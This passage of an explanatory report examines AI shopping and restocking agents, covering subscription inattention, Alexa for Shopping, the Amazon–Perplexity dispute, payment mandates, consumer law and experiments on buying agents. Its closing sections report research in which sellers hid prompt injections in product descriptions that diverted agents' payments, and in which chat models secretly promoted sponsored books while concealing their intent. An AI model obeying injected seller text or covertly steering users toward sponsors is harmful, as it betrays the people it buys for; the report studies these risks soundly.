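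Einav and colleagues found that subscribers canceled at much higher rates in months when their payment cards were replaced. A chart in *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, follows subscribers whose cards were replaced 12 months after they signed up. The share still subscribed drops in that month, then declines at its earlier pace to about 35 percent after two years.

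The researchers estimated that sellers earned, on average, roughly twice what they would have if everyone had cancelled as soon as they stopped valuing the service, assuming the same people had signed up in both cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023), put the increase at between 14 percent and more than 200 percent.

A simplified calculation shows how forgetting to cancel can have such a large effect. Suppose someone wants a $10-a-month service for ten months, which brings the seller $100. Each month after that, the person has some chance of cancelling before the next payment.

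| Monthly chance of cancelling | Extra payments on average | Seller's total revenue | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1.4 | $114 | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | $190 | 90% |
| 4% | 24 | $340 | 240% |

The number of extra payments is (1 − p)/p, where p is the monthly chance of cancelling. The same drop in p therefore adds more revenue when customers already rarely look. Cutting the chance from 42 to 32 percent adds less than one payment, while cutting it from 14 to 4 percent adds about 18. In the 2023 version, people who had taken cash advances on their cards were more inattentive than others. The researchers used cash advances as a sign of low financial sophistication.

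Some people who let a subscription lapse may still have wanted it but found entering the new card number too much trouble. Einav and colleagues therefore estimated one model in which people forget and another in which changing a subscription takes effort. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain argues that the right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A reminder helps someone who forgot, while a simpler cancellation page helps someone put off by the effort. Amazon's emails address forgetting, but they did not prevent the Hermans from paying $28.69.

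The ten services included both digital and other products, so the results may not carry over exactly to detergent. A family would notice six spare bottles sooner than a $10 charge for an unused streaming service, though it might not notice that the price of each bottle had gone up. A seller's agent has less reason to cancel unwanted deliveries than an independent agent that only the user pays, because cancelling them would reduce the seller's income.

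### People use more when they have more

A supplier that overstocks a shop mostly brings forward its future sales to that shop. Fuller shelves can win some sales, but extra cases in the warehouse don't make customers buy more. A household, unlike a shop, uses what it stocks, and it may use more of a product when it has plenty.

Kusum Ailawadi and Scott Neslin tested this in *The Effect of Promotion on Consumption* (1998), with records of what a panel of American households bought. Earlier models assumed that a family used a product at a constant daily rate. Ailawadi and Neslin let the rate depend on how much the family had at home. One of their formulas was

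daily use = S × C / (C + S^f),

where S is the stock at home, C is the family's average daily use, and f measures how little use responds to stock. Suppose C is one pot of yogurt a day. If f is 1, a family with 10 pots eats 0.91 a day and one with 20 eats 0.95, so doubling the stock raises consumption by about 5 percent. If f is 0.7, the figures are 1.66 and 2.19, an increase of about a third.

Both of their formulas fitted the data significantly better than a constant rate. Yogurt consumption responded to stock much more than ketchup consumption did, which is plausible because people can eat yogurt at any time but need something to put ketchup on. In their simulation of the long-term effect of promotions, higher consumption accounted for 35 percent of the extra yogurt sales and 12 percent of the extra ketchup sales, and brand switching accounted for the rest. Baohong Sun reached a similar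 conclusion about yogurt and canned tuna in *Promotion Effect on Endogenous Consumption* (2005), using a model in which shoppers plan ahead for future promotions.

When a household consumes more because it has more at home, a seller has a stronger reason to overstock it than a shop. Suppose a family drinks 15 cans of cola a month plus a quarter of the number it keeps at home. If its agent keeps one month's supply, the family holds 20 cans and drinks 20 a month. If the agent switches to two months' supply, it first raises the stock to 40 cans. The family then drinks 25 a month, so the agent raises the stock to 50, and so on until the family holds 60 cans and drinks 30 a month. The seller ships 40 extra cans to build up the stock, then sells ten more every month than before for as long as the agent keeps two months' supply.

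A limit stated in months of use would not prevent this. Because the extra stock has raised demand, 60 cans is exactly two months' supply for the family, and an accurate sensor in the cupboard would confirm it. A limit of 20 cans would stop the process. A family that enjoys the extra cola may not want such a limit, but it should at least know that the agent's rule is part of why it drinks more.

The panel recorded purchases but not meals. Ailawadi and Neslin inferred consumption from how soon a household bought the product again, so yogurt that was thrown away counted as eaten. Households also chose to buy on promotion, and some may have stocked up because they already planned to eat more, for example before a party. A delivery that an agent orders by itself might therefore have a smaller effect on consumption.

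An experiment that gave households different amounts to keep at home would provide stronger evidence. *When Are Stockpiled Products Consumed Faster?* (2002), by Pierre Chandon and Brian Wansink, combined purchase records with a field study of this kind and reported that larger stocks made people eat convenient foods faster. This result deserves less weight than the others because Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research.

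## Alexa for Shopping and independent agents: who pays the agent and what limits a user can set

Subscribe and Save delivers on dates the customer chose, and an Instant Ink printer responds only to its own ink level. An AI agent can act on an instruction in ordinary words, such as "restock our detergent every month", and choose which detergent to buy. As of late 2026, the user still confirms most restocking. Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's assistant, puts household goods in the user's cart and waits for the user to pay. It completes a purchase without further approval mainly when the user has told it to buy a specific item at a specific price.

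### What Alexa buys and what it leaves in the cart

Amazon launched the assistant in February 2024 as Rufus and merged it with Alexa+, its general assistant, in May 2026. Customers need neither a Prime membership nor an Amazon speaker to use it, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). It had more than 400 million customers in the year to September 2026, as EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026) reports from Amazon's results. Its features have different amounts of authority:

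| Feature | What triggers it | What Alexa does | When the user agrees to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Actions | A date or condition the user sets | Adds goods to the cart or sends a notification | At each checkout |
| Auto Buy | The price falls to the user's target | Orders the item and charges the default payment method | Once, in advance |
| Subscribe and Save changes | The user asks | Skips a delivery or changes the interval | When subscribing |
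| Buy For Me | The user taps a button | Orders from another shop | At the tap |

Scheduled Actions come closest to vendor-managed inventory. Amazon gives pet food, paper towels and detergent as examples of goods that Alexa can restock on a schedule. Alexa researches the products and fills the cart, and the user reviews it and checks out. Save Mart's suppliers also propose orders that a buyer approves, but the buyer can compare each order with an agreed stock level, while a family using Alexa has to remember how much detergent is in the cupboard. The check can be weaker still on a speaker because, according to Amazon's help page *Shopping with Alexa+*, a customer can just tell Alexa to place the order.

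The user can attach conditions to a Scheduled Action. When Amazon launched the merged assistant, it suggested asking Alexa to add a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months. The time since the last purchase is a rough substitute for a stock count. It needs no sensor and limits Alexa to about six bottles a year, however often the price falls. But if the family finishes a bottle in two weeks, Alexa still waits two months. If someone buys sunscreen at a pharmacy, Alexa has no record of it and may add another.

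Auto Buy has more authority because nobody reviews the order. When Modern Retail tested it for *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the user had to tick a box to allow the purchase and then had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. That is much longer than the Dash Button's 15 minutes, but it helps only a customer who notices the order. Danny Deal Guru's *Amazon's New Auto Buy Feature Automates Your Orders Based on Target Prices*, a post on a deals blog, adds that Amazon limits users to one unit per item and 200 active requests, and only for goods it ships from its own warehouses.

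The one-unit limit prevents Alexa from buying seven bottles of detergent on a single request, but it doesn't cap total spending. A user with 200 requests averaging $15 each could owe $3,000 if a sale brought every item down to its target price.

A customer who sets a target price also reveals a price at which they are ready to buy. Suppose a bottle of detergent costs Amazon $5 and sells for $10. A hundred customers have set a target of $8, 60 have set $7 and 40 have set $6. With a single price cut, Amazon can make at most $320 from these customers, by going straight to $7. If it charges $8 one week, $7 the next and $6 the week after, each group buys at its own target and Amazon makes $300 + $120 + $40, or $460. Amazon doesn't explain in its description of Auto Buy how it uses the targets, and other sellers set many of the prices in its store. But a retailer that hides its sales forecast from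 a supplier is guarding against the same kind of loss.

Customers can also ask Alexa to skip a Subscribe and Save delivery or to deliver every three months. This helps people who are put off by the effort of changing a subscription, but not those who have forgotten they have one.

Alexa also lists some products from other shops, which Amazon calls Shop Direct. For some of them, the user can tap Buy For Me. Amazon's software then places the order with the other shop, using the payment and delivery details Amazon has on file. Amazon doesn't sell these goods, so for these orders Alexa is an independent agent. But Amazon describes Shop Direct listings as products its own store doesn't currently sell, so a user can't count on them to find the same bottle of detergent at a lower price elsewhere.

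In November 2026 Amazon began letting invited customers in the United States build a cart by texting the assistant (Tate, 2026, *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*). The same month it brought its shopping agent to Canada, where the agent can help fill a cart and buy essentials (MobileSyrup, 2026, *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada*). Neither report describes restocking without approval, and in early December Amazon still described Scheduled Actions as requiring the user to review the cart and check out.

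### How Amazon earns money from the assistant

Amazon earns a margin on goods it sells itself, a commission on goods that others sell in its store, and fees from advertisers. It reported that shoppers who used its assistant Rufus were over 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase than other shoppers. But someone who asks detailed questions about a coffee machine is probably already close to buying one, so the figure doesn't measure how much the assistant persuades people.

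Advertisers can pay to appear in the assistant's answers. In *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), Amazon Ads told brands that their existing sponsored campaigns would automatically qualify to appear in Alexa for Shopping. It also sells prompts, which are advertisements on search and product pages that open a conversation with Alexa about the product. Nearly 20 percent of shoppers who interact with a prompt keep talking about that brand, and adding prompts to a brand's advertisement increases the purchases it leads to by 6 percent.

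Amazon Ads compares a prompt to a virtual product expert. United States Tobacco's sales staff played a similar role for shops. Kroger could check their advice against its own analysis, but a shopper asking Alexa about dishwasher tablets usually has nothing to check the answer against.

Alexa can also complete the sale through advertisements that Amazon Ads introduced later in June 2026, described in its *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026). Amazon Ads presents this as an advantage over advertisements that only send people to a website. Someone who sees a Papa Johns advertisement on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, can order within the advertisement. Alexa may remember the customer's favourite toppings and suggest a large pepperoni pizza. The customer still has to agree, but the advertiser benefits from what Alexa has learned about the household in earlier conversations.

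Amazon Ads describes advertisements in conversations, search results and product pages, but not brands paying to be the detergent that a Scheduled Action puts in the cart. Still, a user who asks Alexa to restock "detergent" lets Amazon's software choose the brand, and Amazon earns more from some brands than others, for example because their makers advertise. Naming the exact product keeps the choice with the user, who may then miss a cheaper one.

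### Independent agents that order groceries

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a shopping agent called Operator in January 2025. It used websites through its own browser, much as a person would. Instacart, which delivers groceries from other firms' shops, was among the companies that worked with OpenAI. Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* suggested asking for a linguine recipe and having the agent fill a cart with the ingredients. At the time, Instacart covered more than 1,500 grocery and retail brands with over 85,000 stores in North America, so the agent could choose between shops as well as products.

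A journalist tested Operator for *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, published by AARP, an American organisation for older people. When he gave it a grocery list, it told him that his ice cream was out of stock and asked whether he would accept a different brand of plant-based hot dogs. By contrast, the Dash Button terms that the Munich court struck out let Amazon send a substitute without asking.

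In July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with an agent inside ChatGPT that asks for permission before it buys anything. The $20-a-month plan included 40 messages to the agent, and the $200 plan included 400. Because the fees were flat, OpenAI had no reason to prefer a larger order. An agent paid for by subscription can still make mistakes. According to AARP, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs in a newspaper columnist's early test.

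OpenAI has also sought income from sellers. In September 2025 it introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT that charged sellers a small fee for each completed purchase. It pulled back from the checkout in March 2026, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping* (2026). In early 2026 it also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some US users. An agent that only the user pays can therefore become one that sellers pay too, and the user may not notice any difference in how it works.

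Sellers can influence an agent's choices without paying its operator, because the agent reads pages that sellers have arranged. Instacart uses AI to personalise advertisements and suggest replacements for missing items. If a detergent maker buys the top position in Instacart's search results and an agent picks the first suitable bottle, the advertisement has worked.

The agents below reach different shops, and the firms that run them make money in different ways. The third column shows how each firm makes money overall, which may differ from how it makes money from its agent.

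| Agent | Run by | Firm's main income | Shops it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa for Shopping | Amazon | Margins, commissions, advertising, cloud computing | Amazon, plus other shops for goods Amazon doesn't sell |
| ChatGPT's agent | OpenAI | Subscriptions | Websites that don't block it |
| Gemini | Google | Advertising | For checkout in the chat, partners such as Walmart and Wayfair |
| Comet's assistant | Perplexity | Subscriptions | Websites the user can open, including Amazon |
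| Muse | Meta | Advertising | Websites that don't block it, so not Amazon since September 2026 |

In Instacart's and AARP's accounts, the user starts each order. Neither account describes how an agent that restocked unprompted would know when the household was running low.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

An independent agent can compare shops only if it can access them. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. In a letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to identify the agent openly. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

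On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

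According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win on that claim. The court also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

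In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the appeals court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case isn't over, because the appeals court sent it back to the district court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The decision concerned a temporary order and computer-fraud law, and didn't settle whether a shop may forbid agents in its terms of use. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's alert to retailers, calls it an early guidepost.

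Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions of use customers had agreed to.

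*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for the block. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, argued that outside agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. By the same principle, Amazon's own Buy For Me should stay out of any shop that objects.

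The security concerns are reasonable, since a stolen Amazon login would let a thief shop with the household's card. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. It complained that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest detergent may ignore the sponsored listings that Amazon charges brands for.

The appeals court's reasoning protects Perplexity, but if the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also have to answer for what the agent does there. Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts, then reversed course, according to *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article argues that action against users may fit the law better, because a person who appoints an agent is generally liable for its conduct. If Amazon suspended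 a household's account over something its agent did, the household could lose access to its subscriptions.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. If a family buys a bottle of detergent every month, and it costs $9 at Amazon and $11 at the next cheapest shop, using an agent that can't access Amazon costs them an extra $24 a year. The family could check Amazon's price themselves, but they use an agent to avoid doing that.

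### A mandate, field by field

A household needs a way to state what its agent may do, whichever agent it uses. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with Mastercard, American Express and PayPal among its first supporters. The protocol sets out a standard form for these statements, called mandates. Each mandate can carry a digital signature, so the shop, the card company and the user can later check that nobody has altered it.

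If the user is present, the user approves the final cart, with its items and total price. If the user is away, the agent relies on an "intent mandate" that the user approved earlier. Google's first version of the intent mandate had six fields, which a family might fill in as follows:

| Field | Entry for a family's detergent | If the family leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Must the user confirm the cart? | No | Yes. The agent may skip this step only if the user has signed the mandate |
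| Description in ordinary words | Unscented liquid, 1.5 litres, up to $10 | Not allowed |
| Permitted shops | Two named shops | Any shop |
| Permitted products | Two product codes | Any product |
| Must the goods be refundable? | Yes | No |
| Expiry date | 31 March | Not allowed |

Several of these fields address problems that businesses have had with their suppliers. The product codes stop a brand from paying to have its product added to the order. The refund requirement lets the family return a delivery it doesn't want. The expiry date ends a permission the family has forgotten, much as a replaced bank card ended unwanted subscriptions in Einav and colleagues' data.

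The first version has no price field, so the $10 limit has to go in the description, which the agent writes from the user's request and the user confirms. Software can match a product code exactly, but an agent has to interpret a written description. It might reasonably decide that a $9.50 bottle with $4 delivery is within the limit, while the family might reasonably think that delivery counts toward the $10.

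The mandate also has no field for the number of bottles or orders. If the agent orders one bottle every Thursday from 1 January until the mandate expires on 31 March, each order fits the mandate, but the agent buys 13 bottles and the family uses three.

The mandate also can't include a checkable condition about how much is already in the cupboard. The family could write "only when we have fewer than two bottles left" in the description. The shop can check its own name and the product code, and the card company can check the amount, but neither can count the bottles. The agent can't either, unless someone tells it the number or a device reports it. To make the condition enforceable, the family would need something like the sensors in chemical companies' silos, sending the agent a reading before each order.

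### Card tokens, spending caps and returns

The card networks have their own schemes. Mark Nelsen, Visa's head of consumer products, described Visa's to AARP in 2025. Visa replaces the card number with a token that only one agent can use, so a thief can't use a stolen token elsewhere. The agent also logs the shopper's instructions, and Visa compares them with the purchase the agent is about to make. If the shopper asked for eggs under $6, the $31 eggs should fail that comparison. Thirteen bottles of detergent at $9 each would pass, unless the instructions also limited the total. Mastercard has a similar programme called Agent Pay.

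A family can cap its total spending without any of these schemes by giving the agent a prepaid card with $30 on it each month. The agent then can't buy more than three $9 bottles a month, however it interprets its instructions. But a family that uses one bottle a month could still end the year with 24 extra. A spending cap limits how much money a household can lose, so it works well against fraud and wild prices. It prevents overstocking only if the family sets it close to the cost of what it uses, and then the agent can't buy more before a party. Amazon's limit of one unit per Auto Buy request does more to prevent overstocking, because each additional bottle needs another request.

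Returns are the last safeguard, and their terms depend on the seller. Amazon's return policy doesn't cover Buy For Me orders, as AARP points out, so a household that uses one assistant may face a different return policy for each parcel.

### An agent that is loyal to the user

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab want to build an agent that puts the user's interests first. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes agents that are "loyal by design" and lists five tasks: researching a product, buying it, sending feedback to the maker, checking an account and returning the product.

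Their example is a family whose dishwasher has broken. The agent finds well-rated models in Consumer Reports' tests and orders the one the family chooses. When the new machine starts to smell, the agent reports the fault, finds the return policy, arranges the pickup and confirms the refund. The family then chooses another model.

The team plans to start with research, because the agent only has to read. It rates purchases as medium to high in complexity, because they involve payments and need firm confirmation. Returns are the hardest task, because the agent has to check whether the product is still eligible, deal with the shop and the courier, and match the refund to the order.

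Returns would also do the most to discourage overstocking. If an agent could arrange a pickup in seconds, many more families would return the extra bottles, and the shop would have to pay refunds, as a supplier does under a buyback. Shops might respond by charging for pickups or shortening the return period, and a loyal agent would have to consider those terms when choosing where to buy.

So far the project is a plan without test results. The team will first develop a version of each task in which everything goes as intended, and it has left negotiation for later. Restocking isn't one of the five tasks. A family buys a dishwasher perhaps once in ten years and would notice if two arrived, so an agent can handle that purchase well and still be untested on repeat purchases such as detergent.

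An agent's loyalty also depends on who pays it. Consumer Reports takes no advertising, but it earns commissions when readers buy through shop links on its website. If its agent earned commissions the same way, Consumer Reports would gain slightly from larger orders, although it could remove that incentive by passing the commission on to the user.

### The law on orders that software places

American law has recognised contracts made by software for about 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. A family that asked its agent to buy a bottle of detergent will normally have to pay for it, but it is less clear what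 happens if the agent ordered seven bottles instead of one.

The model law lets a person undo an order made by mistake, such as typing 7 instead of 1, if the shop's software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the mistake promptly and return the goods. The drafters were thinking of a person dealing with a shop's software, so the rule may not cover a mistake by the person's own agent.

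The protection against card fraud may not help either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase by someone with the cardholder's permission isn't unauthorised. If an agent had permission to buy detergent and bought too much, the purchase probably falls outside the protection. Federal law also gives Americans no general right to return online purchases because they have changed their minds, so whether they can return the extra detergent depends on the shop's policy.

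In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, online shops have had to provide a cancellation function on their websites, which an agent could presumably use. A family whose agent bought seven bottles of detergent can cancel the order and send them back, though it usually pays the postage. The right to cancel doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, so the agent needs tighter limits on yoghurt than on detergent.

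The Munich court based its Dash Button decision on rules from a 2011 EU directive, which doesn't mention AI agents. When an independent agent presses the order button, the agent has the price, but the user may not have seen it. Unless the agent identifies itself, the shop may not know that no person is looking at the page, so Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves has some merit here too.

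A shop that runs its own agent has less excuse for not giving customers the required information, because it controls the price, the button and the agent. Auto Buy is better than the Dash Button in one respect, since the customer sets a maximum price in advance. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy a European court, because the law requires the information just before the order, and the price may not fall to the maximum until months after the customer set it.

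The United Kingdom has kept the 14-day right and the order-button rule in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, with similar exceptions. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. This power matters for replenishment because few families would sue over one unwanted £8 bottle.

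## Experiments with AI models that buy and restock for someone else

An agent that orders too much detergent may be serving the shop, or it may have misjudged how much the household uses. Suppose a family uses 12 bottles a year, and an agent that only the family pays orders 14. A shop's agent, which runs on the same AI model but has instructions to raise sales, orders 20. Two of its eight surplus bottles come from error, and the other six come from disloyalty, meaning the agent serves someone other than the user. If the family switched to the independent agent, it would avoid those six bottles but still get the other two.

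Research on VMI has dealt almost entirely with suppliers' disloyalty to buyers, because a supplier earns more from a larger order. Most experiments with AI models have instead tested agents that had no reason to favour a seller. These agents still made mistakes, and some were vulnerable to manipulation by sellers.

### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked AI models to buy a good product for a typical person from a page of eight, in categories such as toilet paper and toothpaste. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 versions of the page per category, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Randomizing these features let them measure how much each one affected the choice.

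All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right two. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain ranked list instead of a page.

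The table starts from a product that a model would choose 10 percent of the time and shows its chance after a single change.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each product a score, s. The chance that the AI model picks a product is e^s divided by the sum of e^s for all eight products. For Claude, the badge adds 1.06 to the score, and price contributes −1.62 × ln(price). The badge therefore offsets a price e^(1.06/1.62), or about 1.92, times as high. Claude would be as likely to buy a bottle of detergent with the badge at $19.20 as the same bottle without it at $10. That example probably goes beyond the price changes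 in the test, but the badge clearly matters. Because the shop awards the badge, the shop can influence even an agent that works only for the user.

The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, but advertisers also pay for a better position. For Claude, moving to the top row added 1.22 to a product's score, and the label subtracted 0.14.

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with one right answer. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1 percent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o more than 25 percent. The newer GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9 percent of the time. A 1 percent difference on a $10 bottle is 10 cents. The newest models made almost no errors when the user named a brand, a colour or a budget, so a household that names the exact detergent in its mandate avoids most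 of these problems. Telling the models to prioritise price also weakened the effect of the badge.

Sellers can exploit the models' habits by rewriting product descriptions. The researchers asked another AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the cases, but in the rest it was often large. For example, one toilet paper's share of Claude's purchases rose by 15.4 points. A seller can do this without lying or paying the agent's operator, and a household that lets its agent choose may never read the description.

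A model update can also change which brand a household receives without anyone intending it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring items in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and purchases shifted between products.

### Taking the first offer

The agent in the mock shop only had to read a page, but Microsoft researchers tested agents that also had to ask sellers for offers. Their study, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An AI agent acted for each customer and each business, and a customer's agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

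The researchers valued a successful purchase at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average and the agent finds it for $18, the customer gains $22 ($40 − $18). If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the customer gets no value and loses the $18.

Every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. This bias doesn't hurt the customer when the offers are equally good, but if a fast seller charges $10 for detergent and a slower one charges $8, the agent will often pay $10.

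When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse than it is. They suspect that gains fell because longer lists include more unsuitable sellers, whose early offers the agents accept.

Businesses in the experiments could also cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection, which means hiding text that looks like an instruction to the AI model in a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. When the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or the small open models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that accepted the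 first offer every time in some tests, so an agent that resists fraud may still be a poor shopper.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. This follows from their design, in which only the customer gave the customer's agent a goal. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show whether 2026 models still favour the top row or the first offer.

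### Models that work for a sponsor

Other researchers have tested disloyalty directly by having a model promote particular products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments with 2,012 people for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Each participant chose an e-book to receive, using either a traditional search engine or a chat with one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly chosen a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

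Of the participants who used a search engine, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20 percent expected if promotion had no effect. When a chat model promoted those books, 61.2 percent chose one. Most participants did not notice the promotion, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its effect. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10 percent of the time.

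The participants were choosing a book to receive, so a poor choice mattered little, and they might have resisted more if they had been spending $200 of their own money. But detergent is also a small purchase that few people think about for long. When an agent restocks on its own, the seller doesn't need to persuade a person, because the agent makes the choice.

Users may have a simple defence against sponsored recommendations. Researchers reran four earlier experiments on these recommendations with twelve models for *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which reports that a user's instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the sponsor's advantage with every model. The exception that matters for policy is a harmful sponsored product, where, according to the paper, neither user education nor comparison websites would help.

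This defence suits someone who reads the answer. A family could put the same request in its agent's standing instructions, but it would then have to either read a table before every order or trust the agent to follow it. A shop that runs the agent can also change the instructions that the model receives alongside the family's.

### Orders that drift towards the average

Most tests of order quantity use agents with no sponsor, so wrong orders are errors rather than the result of a sponsor's influence. The simplest test is the newsvendor problem, which uses the same kind of calculation as the calendar example. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B order a product that sells for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The models ordered for 15 rounds and learned the demand and their profit after each one. The best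 order is 225 if a unit costs 3 francs and 75 if it costs 9.

| Cost of a unit | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 francs | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| 9 francs | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |

The figures for people come from an experiment published in 2000. Both people and models ordered too close to 150, the average demand, but the models hardly reacted to the cost. GPT-4 cut its order only from 182 to 175 when the cost tripled to 9 francs. At that cost, a shop that always ordered 175 would lose about 84 francs a round, while one that always ordered 75 would earn about 114.

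A household agent with the same habit would buy too little of products that keep well, such as detergent, and too much of products that spoil, such as salad.

The bias remained when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order, but it depended on the pattern of demand. When demand was skewed, with a few days of very high demand, GPT-4o came within four units of the best order at both costs.

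Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured the same pull with a single number, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

α measures how far a model's order shifts from the best order toward average demand. If average demand is 150 and the best order is 225, a model with an α of 0 orders 225 and one with an α of 1 orders 150. In the tests, GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.4, which would mean an order of 195, and GPT-4o had an α of up to 1. DeepSeek-V3 reached about 1.4, which would mean an order of about 120, below the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no such bias. Prompting Qwen-2.5 to reflect before answering cut its α from 0.7 to about 0.26.

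The models also restocked a product over many periods, with demand and delivery times varying at random. GPT-4.1 kept enough stock for 2.4 periods of demand on average and ran out in 25 percent of periods. Qwen-2.5 kept enough for 6.8 periods but ran out just as often, presumably because much of its stock arrived at the wrong time. DeepSeek-V3 kept enough for only 1.7 periods and ran out in 54 percent of them.

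### Spare stock at any price

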